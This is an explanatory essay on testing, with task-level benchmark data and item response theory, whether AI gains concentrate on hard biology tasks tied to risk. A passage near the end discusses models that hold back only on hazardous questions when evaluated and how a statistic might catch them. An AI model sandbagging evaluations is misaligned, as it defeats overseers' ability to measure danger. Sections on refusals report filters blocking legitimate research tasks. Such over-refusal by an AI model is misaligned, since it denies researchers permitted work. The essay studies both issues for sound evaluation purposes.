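# Whether recent AI gains concentrate on hard tasks linked to real-world risk, and how to test this with benchmark data

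## What the claim says and what it would take to test it

In August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND reported in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in these benchmarks are "no longer informative" about differences between AI models. They added that some tasks still separate the models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". The finding covers only dual-use biology benchmarks, and testing whether it also holds in chemistry, in cybersecurity or on long tasks would require evidence from each of those areas.

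### The terms

A benchmark is a standardised test that developers and researchers run on many AI models to compare them. It consists of tasks, each of which is a scored question or exercise. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, asks about practical laboratory work in virology. Its makers tried to write questions that a web search would not answer, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Other benchmarks use plain multiple-choice questions about protocols or figures, and some set multi-step exercises for AI agents, which are systems that can use tools and act on their own.

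A frontier model is one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose systems of its day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in roughly this sense in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped produce. They use "dual-use" for science that serves good ends, such as medicine, but that someone could also misuse to make a biological or chemical weapon.

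A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could materially help cause large-scale harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI help than with the tools they already had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift on malicious tasks relative to existing public tools. The amount of uplift depends on the tools used for comparison. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a new model could show large uplift on that measure and none over the previous model.

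A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the ceiling that it cannot rank the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation: the top models' scores differ by no more than statistical noise, and they approach the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation, because a better training method may separate the models again. To measure the bunching, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then compute an index exp(−R²), which is 1 for a tie and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

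That count is less certain than it looks. The index measures only how closely the top scores bunch together, so the 29 can include benchmarks on which scores have stagnated. The index also depends on how much weight the standard error gives to the number of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. Akhtar and colleagues' default setting treats the 400 tasks as if they were 20 (the square root), which gives an index of about 0.86. Counting all 400 gives about 0.05. When they counted every task in full across their whole set, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

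### Three statements in one

RAND's finding is about tasks, which is a finer unit than a benchmark, and it joins three statements:

1. Many tasks no longer tell current models apart.
2. Recent gains fall mainly on hard tasks.
3. Those hard tasks matter for real-world harm.

Any of them can be true while another is false. A benchmark of chess problems might consist mostly of solved tasks and show all its recent gains on the hardest ones, yet have no bearing on harm. An exercise might also closely reproduce a step towards a weapon but show no recent gain. The first two are linked, though, because a model has little room to improve on a task that earlier models nearly always got right. Once the easy tasks are solved, some concentration of gains on harder ones follows from arithmetic alone.

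The statement about harm could mean that someone has given a reasoned argument that a task reflects a step on a path to serious harm. It could also make the stronger claim that a model that does better on the task makes harm more likely. RAND's word "theorized" fits the weaker reading, so the wording doesn't support treating the finding as a measurement of rising danger.

### Why an average score cannot settle the matter

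Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 60 of them easy and 40 so hard that no model has solved any. An earlier model solves 50 of the easy tasks. Two newer models, A and B, each score 10 points higher than the earlier model.

| Model | Easy tasks solved (of 60) | Hard tasks solved (of 40) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 60% |

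Model A now solves all the easy tasks. Model B still fails the ten easy tasks that the earlier model failed, but it solves ten tasks that no model could solve before. Anyone who sees only the last column will conclude that the two models made the same progress.

The overall score doesn't show whether the other two statements are true either. All three models solve the same 50 easy tasks and fail the same 30 hard ones, so 80 of the 100 tasks don't distinguish between them, even though a top score of 60% suggests that the benchmark has plenty of room left. Suppose also that 15 of the hard tasks concern steps towards a weapon and the other 25 concern harmless specialist knowledge. Model B's ten successes on hard tasks could all be in either group, and its score would be 60% in both cases.

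Real averages raise the same difficulty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The later models score markedly higher, even though their test is harder. Better models or contamination (benchmark questions in the training data) could explain this, and the averages do not distinguish the two. Averages can also mislead about whether two benchmarks measure the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) identifies a few pairs whose overall scores correlate, although separate underlying abilities fit the task-by-task answers better than a shared one.

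### Who uses the answer

Developers need to measure performance on hard, risk-related tasks to decide whether a model has reached a safety threshold. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues. In these documents, a company commits to certain protections once its models reach stated levels of capability or risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two such levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

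In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic used several automated tests as evidence on CB-1 and set a score it would consider notable for each. For the VCT, that threshold was the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 0.59 to 0.56, and Anthropic does not regard the deviations as meaningful. All three models are far above the threshold, so their average scores are little help in finding out what the newest can do that the others could not.

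The decision on CB-2 relies more on expert judgement. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross that threshold, largely because experts who probed the model found weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 but called it much less clear than for previous models. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.1 but objects that it may have relied on fewer than ten experts. It asks for new automated tests aimed at the bottlenecks to catastrophic harm. Those tests would need tasks of the kind RAND describes, hard enough to separate current models and supported by an argument that links them to an important step towards such harm.

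Uncertainty about a model's risks can be enough to make a developer act. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra protections because they could not rule out a biological or chemical risk, although they could not show that there was one. A task-level analysis could reduce this uncertainty by providing evidence for or against such a risk.

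Government institutes test models independently of the companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack six times, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Anterola and colleagues cite these results and propose a minimum rule under which any full completion within a fixed computing budget would trigger stronger safeguards at every company. Such a rule depends on a model's first success at one hard task, which would barely change an average score over hundreds of tasks.

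The remaining users are people who write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and developers or regulators can base a decision on it. To argue that a model is safe because it cannot perform some step, the writer needs tasks that the model still fails and good reason to think that those tasks represent the step. If the model has solved them all, the case has to rest on safeguards instead. The task-level finding does not settle whether a risk is acceptable in any of these uses. Like other benchmark evidence, it belongs to risk analysis, which estimates likelihood and consequences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates risk analysis from risk evaluation, which compares the estimate with criteria that an organisation has set beforehand.

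### What would count against each statement

The claim that many tasks no longer distinguish between models would be wrong if, on most tasks, the stronger current frontier models consistently succeeded where the weaker ones failed. Testing this takes more than one run per model, because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The claim could also be true only because many tasks are faulty. Every model, good or bad, fails a task with a wrong answer key or a broken test, so the task can't separate them. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, where OpenAI found that many of the frequently failed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. If a large share of the uninformative tasks in a biology benchmark were faulty in this way, we couldn't infer that models had mastered the material.

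The clearest evidence against the claim that recent gains fall mainly on hard tasks would be gains spread evenly across difficulty levels, or gains like those of model A in the table. The claim would also be much weaker if the concentration were no greater than it has to be, given that tasks already solved leave no room for improvement, or if it disappeared when older and newer models had the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Contamination is harder to rule out, because a model that has seen the answers to hard questions will produce the same pattern that RAND reports.

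The statement about harm would lose its support if specialists who did not know the models' results judged the newly solved tasks to be no closer to a weapon than the rest. The argument that a task is relevant can also fail on inspection, as happened with one of Anthropic's biology tests. In this test, a model must design DNA fragments that would pass DNA synthesis companies' screening and then assemble into a virus. The test is hard (Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens) and sounds as close to harm as a computer test can be, but Anthropic plans to drop it because it is increasingly concerned that the results don't meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

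Even sound tasks may test the wrong stages of weapon development. According to Anterola and colleagues, existing biology tests fall disproportionately on stages where the main barrier is information, and there are no agreed AI tests for formulation of the agent or the stage after it, where the potential consequences are greatest. A model could therefore improve on every hard task available without reducing the main practical obstacles. Testing the strong reading also requires checking whether people do better with the model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied this because rising benchmark scores had not settled the question for novices. Developers' own frameworks also require more than high scores. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that they largely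 require non-expert users, help that makes it possible to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and an uplift of meaningful size.

### The order of work

Testing the claim requires results on each task from many models, collected under comparable conditions. These are often missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, uses average scores because results on individual questions were not available for many of them. Where such results exist, they form a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per task. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use this table to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies it to safety benchmarks.

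With those estimates, an analyst can separate the informative tasks from the solved, unsolved and faulty ones. Specialists then judge which tasks matter for harm, preferably before they learn which ones the newest models have solved, since knowing this could bias their judgement. The analyst tests for concentration after both steps. Biology and chemistry are the natural place to start, because RAND's finding comes from biology. Testing cybersecurity and long tasks would show whether the pattern extends further. Uplift trials, which compare people with and without a model's help, provide evidence about the last step, from better scores to actual harm.

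## Collecting task-by-task results that can be compared

Every later step of the analysis starts from the response matrix. If each model attempts each task once, a cell holds a success or a failure. With repeated runs it holds a count. In this invented fragment, two models attempted four tasks ten times each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | refused every time |
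| Newer model | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If a refusal counts as a failure, the average score rises from 32.5% to 60%, but the averages don't show which tasks the eleven extra successes come from. Five come from task 2, which the newer model solves more reliably. The other six come from task 4 and may not reflect any gain in ability, because nobody knows how the older model would have done if it had tried.

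### Models, runs and tools

The table needs several models from each generation, preferably from different developers. Otherwise, a change in one company's training or safeguards could look like progress across the field. The table also needs some weaker models, because only models that fail some of the easier tasks can help rank those tasks by difficulty.

Running the older models again is safer than copying their scores from launch reports. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared format and database for evaluation results, reports that different testing software produces different scores for nominally identical evaluations. A rerun also needs to record the exact model version and date, since a company can change the model it serves under the same name. LatchBio, which runs biology benchmarks, found that the version of xAI's Grok 4.6 available when it ran its test did much better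 on a refusal benchmark than the versions it had tested earlier.

The number of runs per task varies between studies. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) ran each task three times. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 542 prompts that tests which biology requests models refuse, used ten runs. The difference matters for tasks that a model solves only some of the time. A model that solves a task half the time will fail all three runs one time in eight, but all ten only about one time in a thousand.

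It is better to keep the counts in the matrix than to turn them into a yes or no, which loses information and makes the result depend on the cut-off. When Marshall and colleagues counted a prompt as refused if a model declined it in at least seven of ten runs, ten of the 398 prompts that models ought to refuse were refused by all 52 models. With a cut-off of ten out of ten, the number fell to four.

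A score averaged over repeated runs also shouldn't be compared with a score that counts the best of several attempts. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. If the older model's result is an average and the newer model's is its best of five, the newer model will look far stronger even if the two are identical.

Tools and computing budgets can have effects as large as a new generation of models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, cites earlier research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised benchmark performance enough to rival significantly larger models. Scores also depend on the harness, the software through which a model uses tools and works through several steps. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group,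 tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found strong biological reasoning alongside simple mistakes, such as wrongly indented Python scripts. A harness that corrected these mistakes would raise the score even if the model's biological reasoning had not improved.

An analyst can give every model the same tools and budget, or give each model the best set-up found for it. The first design isolates the change in the model. The second comes closer to what a determined user could achieve, but it mixes progress in models with progress in the software around them. The first design should be the main one for claims about what new models can do that old ones could not.

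### How answers are graded

A model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions will be right a quarter of the time on average. If it can solve a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model that can solve 20% of the questions will score 40% on average, and one that can solve 60% will score 70%, so guessing reduces a 40-point gain in the share of questions solved to a 30-point gain in score.

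Guessing can also produce a false gain if newer models get better at spotting telltale patterns in the options, which McCaslin and colleagues warn multiple-choice tests may contain. Questions that ask for every correct option are harder to guess. With five statements, at least one of them correct, a blind guess succeeds one time in 31. Scores from different formats of a test cannot be compared. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open answers to make it harder for its o3 model. Scores on the two versions should be recorded in separate columns.

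Open-ended answers need a grader, and expert graders are slow and expensive. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automated grader for laboratory protocols at RAND, described in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*. Their preliminary checks suggested that it performed as well as human experts, but they want a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. Marshall and colleagues used a jury of three models to decide whether an answer contained what the user had asked for. The three models agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded, and human and model grades agreed at a similar rate.

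That is good agreement on a fairly simple judgement. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested graders from three model families on 7,200 harder judgements about how much usable information remains in an answer after a safeguard has acted on it. When the graders scored several criteria at once, none passed the checks he had fixed in advance. In a follow-up, grading one criterion at a time made them better at detecting deliberate edits. High average agreement can also hide poor agreement on the hardest tasks, where recent gains are supposed to be concentrated, so experts should check a sample of those separately. McCaslin and colleagues add that automated graders tend to favour answers from their own model family, which could bias a comparison if one generation includes more models from that family.

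### Refusals

A refusal can come from a provider's filter, which blocks the request before the model works on it, or from the model itself. In both cases the matrix contains no evidence about the model's ability on that task, and such gaps are seldom random.

Wintermute and colleagues measured refusals on two sets of tasks. The 61 Routine tasks are legitimate work from published research, but they often contain alarming vocabulary. One, for example, asks for molecules that bind a cobra toxin, a request that resembles antivenom work. The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional requests that conceal a hazard, for instance in an attached sequence file. The team tested 16 pairings of a model with a harness over 5,136 runs. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks, and nearly every pairing refused Routine tasks more often.

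Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters. For GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to wording, citing the 0.91 correlation between the two refusal rates across pairings. However, developers that differ only in overall caution would produce the same correlation. The higher refusal rate on legitimate tasks is better evidence for their view. In the response matrix, harmless tasks about toxins or viruses can therefore look hard, while a hazardous task in bland language may pass the filters.

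Refusal policies also differ between companies and change over time. Mahato found that provider refusals alone removed 33.1% of a set of legitimate biology questions for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none for Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, using the same prompts and grading. On prompts that models ought to refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's fell by 15, Grok 4.20's fell by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's hardly changed. If a capability test had used those prompts and counted refusals as failures, GPT-5.5 could have appeared to gain ability on the most hazardous material.

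How we count refusals can determine the result. Suppose a benchmark has 80 ordinary tasks and 20 hazardous ones. Two model generations have the same ability, and each can solve 60 of the ordinary tasks and 10 of the hazardous ones. The older generation refuses all the hazardous tasks and the newer one refuses none.

| Treatment of refusals | Older | Newer | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60% | 70% | 10-point gain, all on hazardous tasks |
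| Leave out of each model's score | 75% | 70% | 5-point loss |
| Compare only tasks both attempted | 75% | 75% | None, but no hazardous task remains |
| Test both without refusals | 70% | 70% | None |

Counting refusals as failures produces the pattern that RAND reports, even with no change in ability. Scoring refusals this way is better suited to measuring what an ordinary user can get from the product as sold.

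Leaving refusals out removes that error but can leave a small and unusual sample. On one of SecureBio's pathogen tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, so the higher score is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4 knows more. Comparing only the tasks that both models attempted is fairer, but it can remove the tasks of greatest interest.

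A version without refusals gives the most direct evidence, but only the developer can supply it for a closed model. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests, yet the model still wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at one task. Training a model not to refuse can also lower its scores. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological evaluations in which an OpenAI model scored better with its safeguards than without them. An analyst therefore has to treat both model generations the same way, and should not assume that a version without safeguards shows the most a model can do.

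Refusals can be hard to classify. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 decline a task and then continue, sometimes completing it. On one protein-design task, every run contained a refusal statement, so excluding refusals left no runs to score, even though some of the answers had earned marks. The grader has to judge the whole output, and the matrix should have a separate code for refusals and show whether the filter or the model declined. The analyst can then calculate the result under each way of treating refusals, since a gain that appears only when refusals count as failures is not good evidence of new ability.

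### Questions that models may have seen

Contamination can be accidental or deliberate. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds that large benchmarks often combine several earlier ones, which makes it harder to trace where a question has already appeared. Contamination favours newer models because they were trained later and had more chances to see the answers.

The response matrix allows a partial test for contamination. If the newer generation gains much more on public tasks than on private tasks of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely cause. A jump on tasks published after the older models' training data ended, but before the newer models' did, may also reflect contamination. Neither test is conclusive, because private tasks may differ from public ones in other ways.

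Keeping questions private protects them but makes outside checks harder. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to their full set of tasks and have published only two examples. Researchers can still publish results without releasing the questions. Marshall and colleagues published a chart of how each of 52 models usually responded to each of 398 prompts, but withheld the name of the theme that the models most often failed to refuse.

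### What developers disclose

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for the reports that companies publish with new models, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

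Several criteria affect whether two sets of results can be compared. Developers should report the number of tasks and how they chose any subset. They should name the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the tools, and the limits on time or text, and say how much refusals affected the result. They should also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and any check of an automated grader against experts. If publishing details would be dangerous, developers can share them with an independent body that vouches for them.

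A report could meet every STREAM criterion and still not contain a response matrix. STREAM requires summary statistics and one example task, and only encourages a plot of the full distribution of results.

Researchers have been asking for more detailed results since at least 2023, when Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues criticised the reliance on aggregate scores in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. According to the Santa Fe Institute, they recommended releasing a model's result on every test question, but co-author Melanie Mitchell cautioned that new publishing habits would not be enough because so much development happens in industry. In 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* still describes these question-level results as rarely shared and routinely discarded, though it gives no percentage.

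Task-by-task records are patchy. The OpenEval archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 tasks, but these would fill only about 15% of a table pairing every model with every task. The database behind *Every Eval Ever* covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but contributors don't have to include results for individual tasks.

### Signs that two generations were not tested alike

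Any of these is a reason to rerun the tests, or at least to repeat the analysis without the affected tasks:

- The older models' scores come from their launch reports and the newer models' scores from fresh runs.
- The report gives a model's name but no version or test date.
- One generation had more attempts per task, or the report sets an average against a best result.
- Only the newer models had web search, a better harness or a larger reasoning budget.
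- Refusal rates differ widely, or the report does not give them.
- Many of the newly solved tasks are ones that the older models refused.
- The evaluators switched off safeguards for one generation only.
- The number of tasks, the answer format or the grader changed between the two rounds.
- Gains are much larger on public tasks than on private ones.
- One generation has many more runs that crashed or returned nothing, and the report counts them as failures.

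## Estimating task difficulty and model ability together

The simplest measure of a task's difficulty is the share of models that fail it. This works when every model has attempted every task, but it can mislead when some results are missing. A task that half of the strongest models fail is harder than one that half of the weakest models fail, even though the share is the same. Similarly, a model's average score will understate its ability if it attempted mostly hard tasks. Item response theory (IRT) avoids both problems by estimating difficulty and ability together.

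Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) for human exams. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-parameter version to language models and traces it back to Lord (1952) and Birnbaum (1968).

### The two-parameter version

The formula is easiest to derive from odds. If a model has a 75% chance of solving a task, the odds are 3 to 1, or three successes for each failure. The two-parameter version assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with ability:

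ln(P / (1 − P)) = *a*(θ − *b*)

P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the right-hand side is zero and the model has an even chance. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by exp(*a*), which is about 4.5 when *a* is 1.5. Solving for P gives the usual form:

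P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

On a graph this is an S-shaped curve. Changing *b* shifts the curve left or right, and changing *a* makes it steeper or flatter. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of a steep task, with *a* at about 2.45. Suppose one model's ability is a quarter of a unit above that task's difficulty and another's is a quarter of a unit below. Their chances of success are about 65% and 35%. On a task with *a* at 0.5, they would be 53% and 47%, and it would take many such tasks to tell the two models apart.

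### Information

Information is how much one result on a task narrows the estimate of a model's ability. It depends on how fast the chance of success changes with ability, and on how noisy a single result is. The slope of the curve is *a*P(1 − P), and the variance of one pass-or-fail result is P(1 − P). Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

I = (*a*P(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = *a*²P(1 − P)

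P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens when the task's difficulty equals the model's ability. The information is then *a*²/4, and it falls towards zero as success or failure becomes nearly certain. If a strong model solves a very easy task, we learn little about its ability, because a much weaker model would probably have solved it too.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5 and attempts five tasks, all with *a* = 1.5:

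| Difficulty (*b*) | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The tasks with difficulties of 0.75 and 2 supply nearly four-fifths of the information. If the results are independent, the total information is the sum over the tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that total. Here the total is about 1.16 and the standard error about 0.93. A set of five tasks with a difficulty of 2 would reduce the standard error to 0.64. A set of five with a difficulty of −2 would raise it to about 4, which is too large to be useful on a scale where most models lie between −2 and 2.

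For a weaker model, with an ability of −2, the easiest of the same five tasks is the most informative, and the two hardest provide almost no information. Hofmann and colleagues also showed that the most informative tasks depend on ability, using HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. They simulated a model whose ability rose steadily during training, and the most informative tasks changed from very easy to very difficult.

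High discrimination helps only when a model's ability is near the task's difficulty. A task with *a* = 3 has a peak information of 2.25, four times the peak for *a* = 1.5. But for a model whose ability is two units from the task's difficulty, the task with *a* = 3 gives 0.02 and the task with *a* = 1.5 gives 0.10.

### Fitting it to a response matrix

The models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties are unknown in advance, so the software searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses a method that starts from rough guesses. It finds the best ability for each AI model while holding the task values fixed, then finds the best difficulty and discrimination for each task while holding the abilities fixed. It repeats these two steps until the values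 settle. If a model attempted a task ten times, the calculation can use the number of successes directly.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted chances unchanged. Analysts fix the scale by convention, often by setting the models' average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 2 then means two standard deviations above the average model in that table, and adding weak models would raise that difficulty. Difficulties from separate analyses are comparable only if the scales are linked, such as by tasks or models that appear in both. Formulas also vary. Takayama and Shimizu put a constant of 1.702 in the exponent, so a discrimination of 1.5 in the formula above would be about 0.88 in theirs.

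Missing results in the table do little harm if they are unrelated to how the models would have performed. Refusals often break this condition. The method also assumes that once we know a model's ability, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. Ten questions about the same virus or attached file may violate this assumption, because a model that knows the virus will do well on all ten. The fit would then count one piece of evidence several times and overstate its precision.

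An ability estimate does not show whether a model solved easy or hard tasks. If all tasks have the same discrimination and two models attempt the same tasks, their estimates depend only on how many they solve. Models A and B in the first section's table solved the same number of tasks, so they would get the same ability estimate, even though only B solved any hard ones. When discrimination varies between tasks, each success counts in proportion to the task's discrimination, *a*, regardless of its difficulty. To find out whether gains fall on hard tasks, an analyst has to check the results on each task.

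A person-fit statistic can flag an odd pattern, such as a model that fails easy tasks and solves hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests one on models told to behave with maximum caution because they were being evaluated. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models, the statistic caught at least 90% of runs in which the caution applied only to some tasks. It caught only 35% of runs in which the caution applied to all tasks, because uniform caution looks much like a different level of ability. A model that held back only on hazardous biology questions would make those questions look harder than they are, and a person-fit statistic might reveal this. The study used prompts to change the models' behaviour, and a model trained to hold back might be harder to catch.

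### One parameter or three

The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives every task the same discrimination. For 500 tasks, the software estimates 500 difficulties and no separate discriminations, so the fit is more stable. But this version treats a vague question and a precise one as equally good evidence.

The three-parameter version adds a floor, *c*, for guessing:

P(success) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

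On a question with four options, the guessing rate *c* is about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the difficulty *b* then succeeds 62.5% of the time, so *b* marks an even chance of success only if we exclude lucky guesses. Guessing also makes each result less informative about ability. When ability equals difficulty, the information from one result (the squared slope of the success curve divided by the variance of the result) falls by 40%, from 0.25*a*² to 0.15*a*².

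*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares these versions on eight benchmarks. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and the fitted discriminations within each benchmark varied roughly tenfold. The one-parameter version still scored better on seven of the eight under BIC, a widely used criterion, while the two-parameter version scored better on all eight under AIC. The penalty for each additional parameter is 2 under AIC, but under BIC it is the logarithm of the number of models, and that logarithm was about 5 here. The team chose two parameters, partly because assuming equal discriminations would have made it impossible to identify the tasks with the highest discrimination.

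The guessing floor improved the fit, by AIC, on only one benchmark, HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The team suspects that lenient grading there let some bad answers pass. Most of the eight benchmarks grade free-text answers, so multiple-choice biology tests may still need a floor. On multiple-choice tests, the chance of a lucky guess is known, so an analyst can set *c* in advance instead of estimating it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) did this in the first stage of its analysis, with a floor of one half for two options and one quarter for four.

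The one-parameter version is the safer starting point when the table has few models, because the two-parameter version needs more models or extra assumptions to stabilize the fit. A floor on the probability of success makes sense for tasks that can be solved by guessing.

A question's difficulty can still vary under the simpler, one-parameter formula. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty rankings of the same questions in different languages. With this formula, the average correlation between languages was about 0.5, both for MMLU and for a set of mathematics problems. Difficulty depends on a task's wording and the models that attempt it, as well as the knowledge it requires.

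### Few models, many tasks

The main weakness of IRT for testing a claim like RAND's is that AI evaluations usually have few models and many questions, whereas a human exam may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions.

Suppose a table has six models, and three of them solve a task purely by luck. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, so the chance that the lucky three are the three strongest is 1 in 20. Among 500 such tasks, about 25 would appear to separate strong models from weak ones perfectly. The best-fitting curve for those tasks is a vertical step, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If all six models solve a task, or all fail it, the difficulty estimate has no finite value either.

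*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measures how serious this is in a much larger table. The researchers collected one response per task from up to 192 models on the eight benchmarks, and kept 5,067 tasks after removing those with no usable variation. A success meant a safe or truthful answer, so "ability" here is a tendency to behave as the benchmark rewards, not skill in biology. The researchers split the models at random into two halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second. The tasks kept 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench, another test of refusals, and 38% on HarmBench.

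The team then added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates back unless the data strongly support them. The figures rose to 68% and 76%. Some of this improvement is automatic, since a very strong prior would force every task to nearly the same discrimination in both halves and push the figure toward 100% without revealing anything new about the tasks. That does not seem to have happened here, because the priors left most of the estimates unchanged, but an analyst choosing a prior should also check how well the fit predicts held-out results. Even with priors, the tasks with the highest apparent discrimination lost a quarter to a third of it in the second half.

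In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in task estimates falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Adding tasks improves the estimates of ability but does not solve this problem. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its own results, but it does not increase the number of models.

A table can also have fewer independent models than it lists, because many are variants of the same system. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models to avoid pairs whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Such overlap matters especially for frontier models, since only a few companies build them and each releases several versions.

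Fitting can also fail on a large table if the tasks are poor. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) used public leaderboard data covering 2,211 models and six benchmarks. A standard fitting package failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks, which they attribute to badly conditioned data. A typical cause of bad conditioning is results that hardly vary across models.

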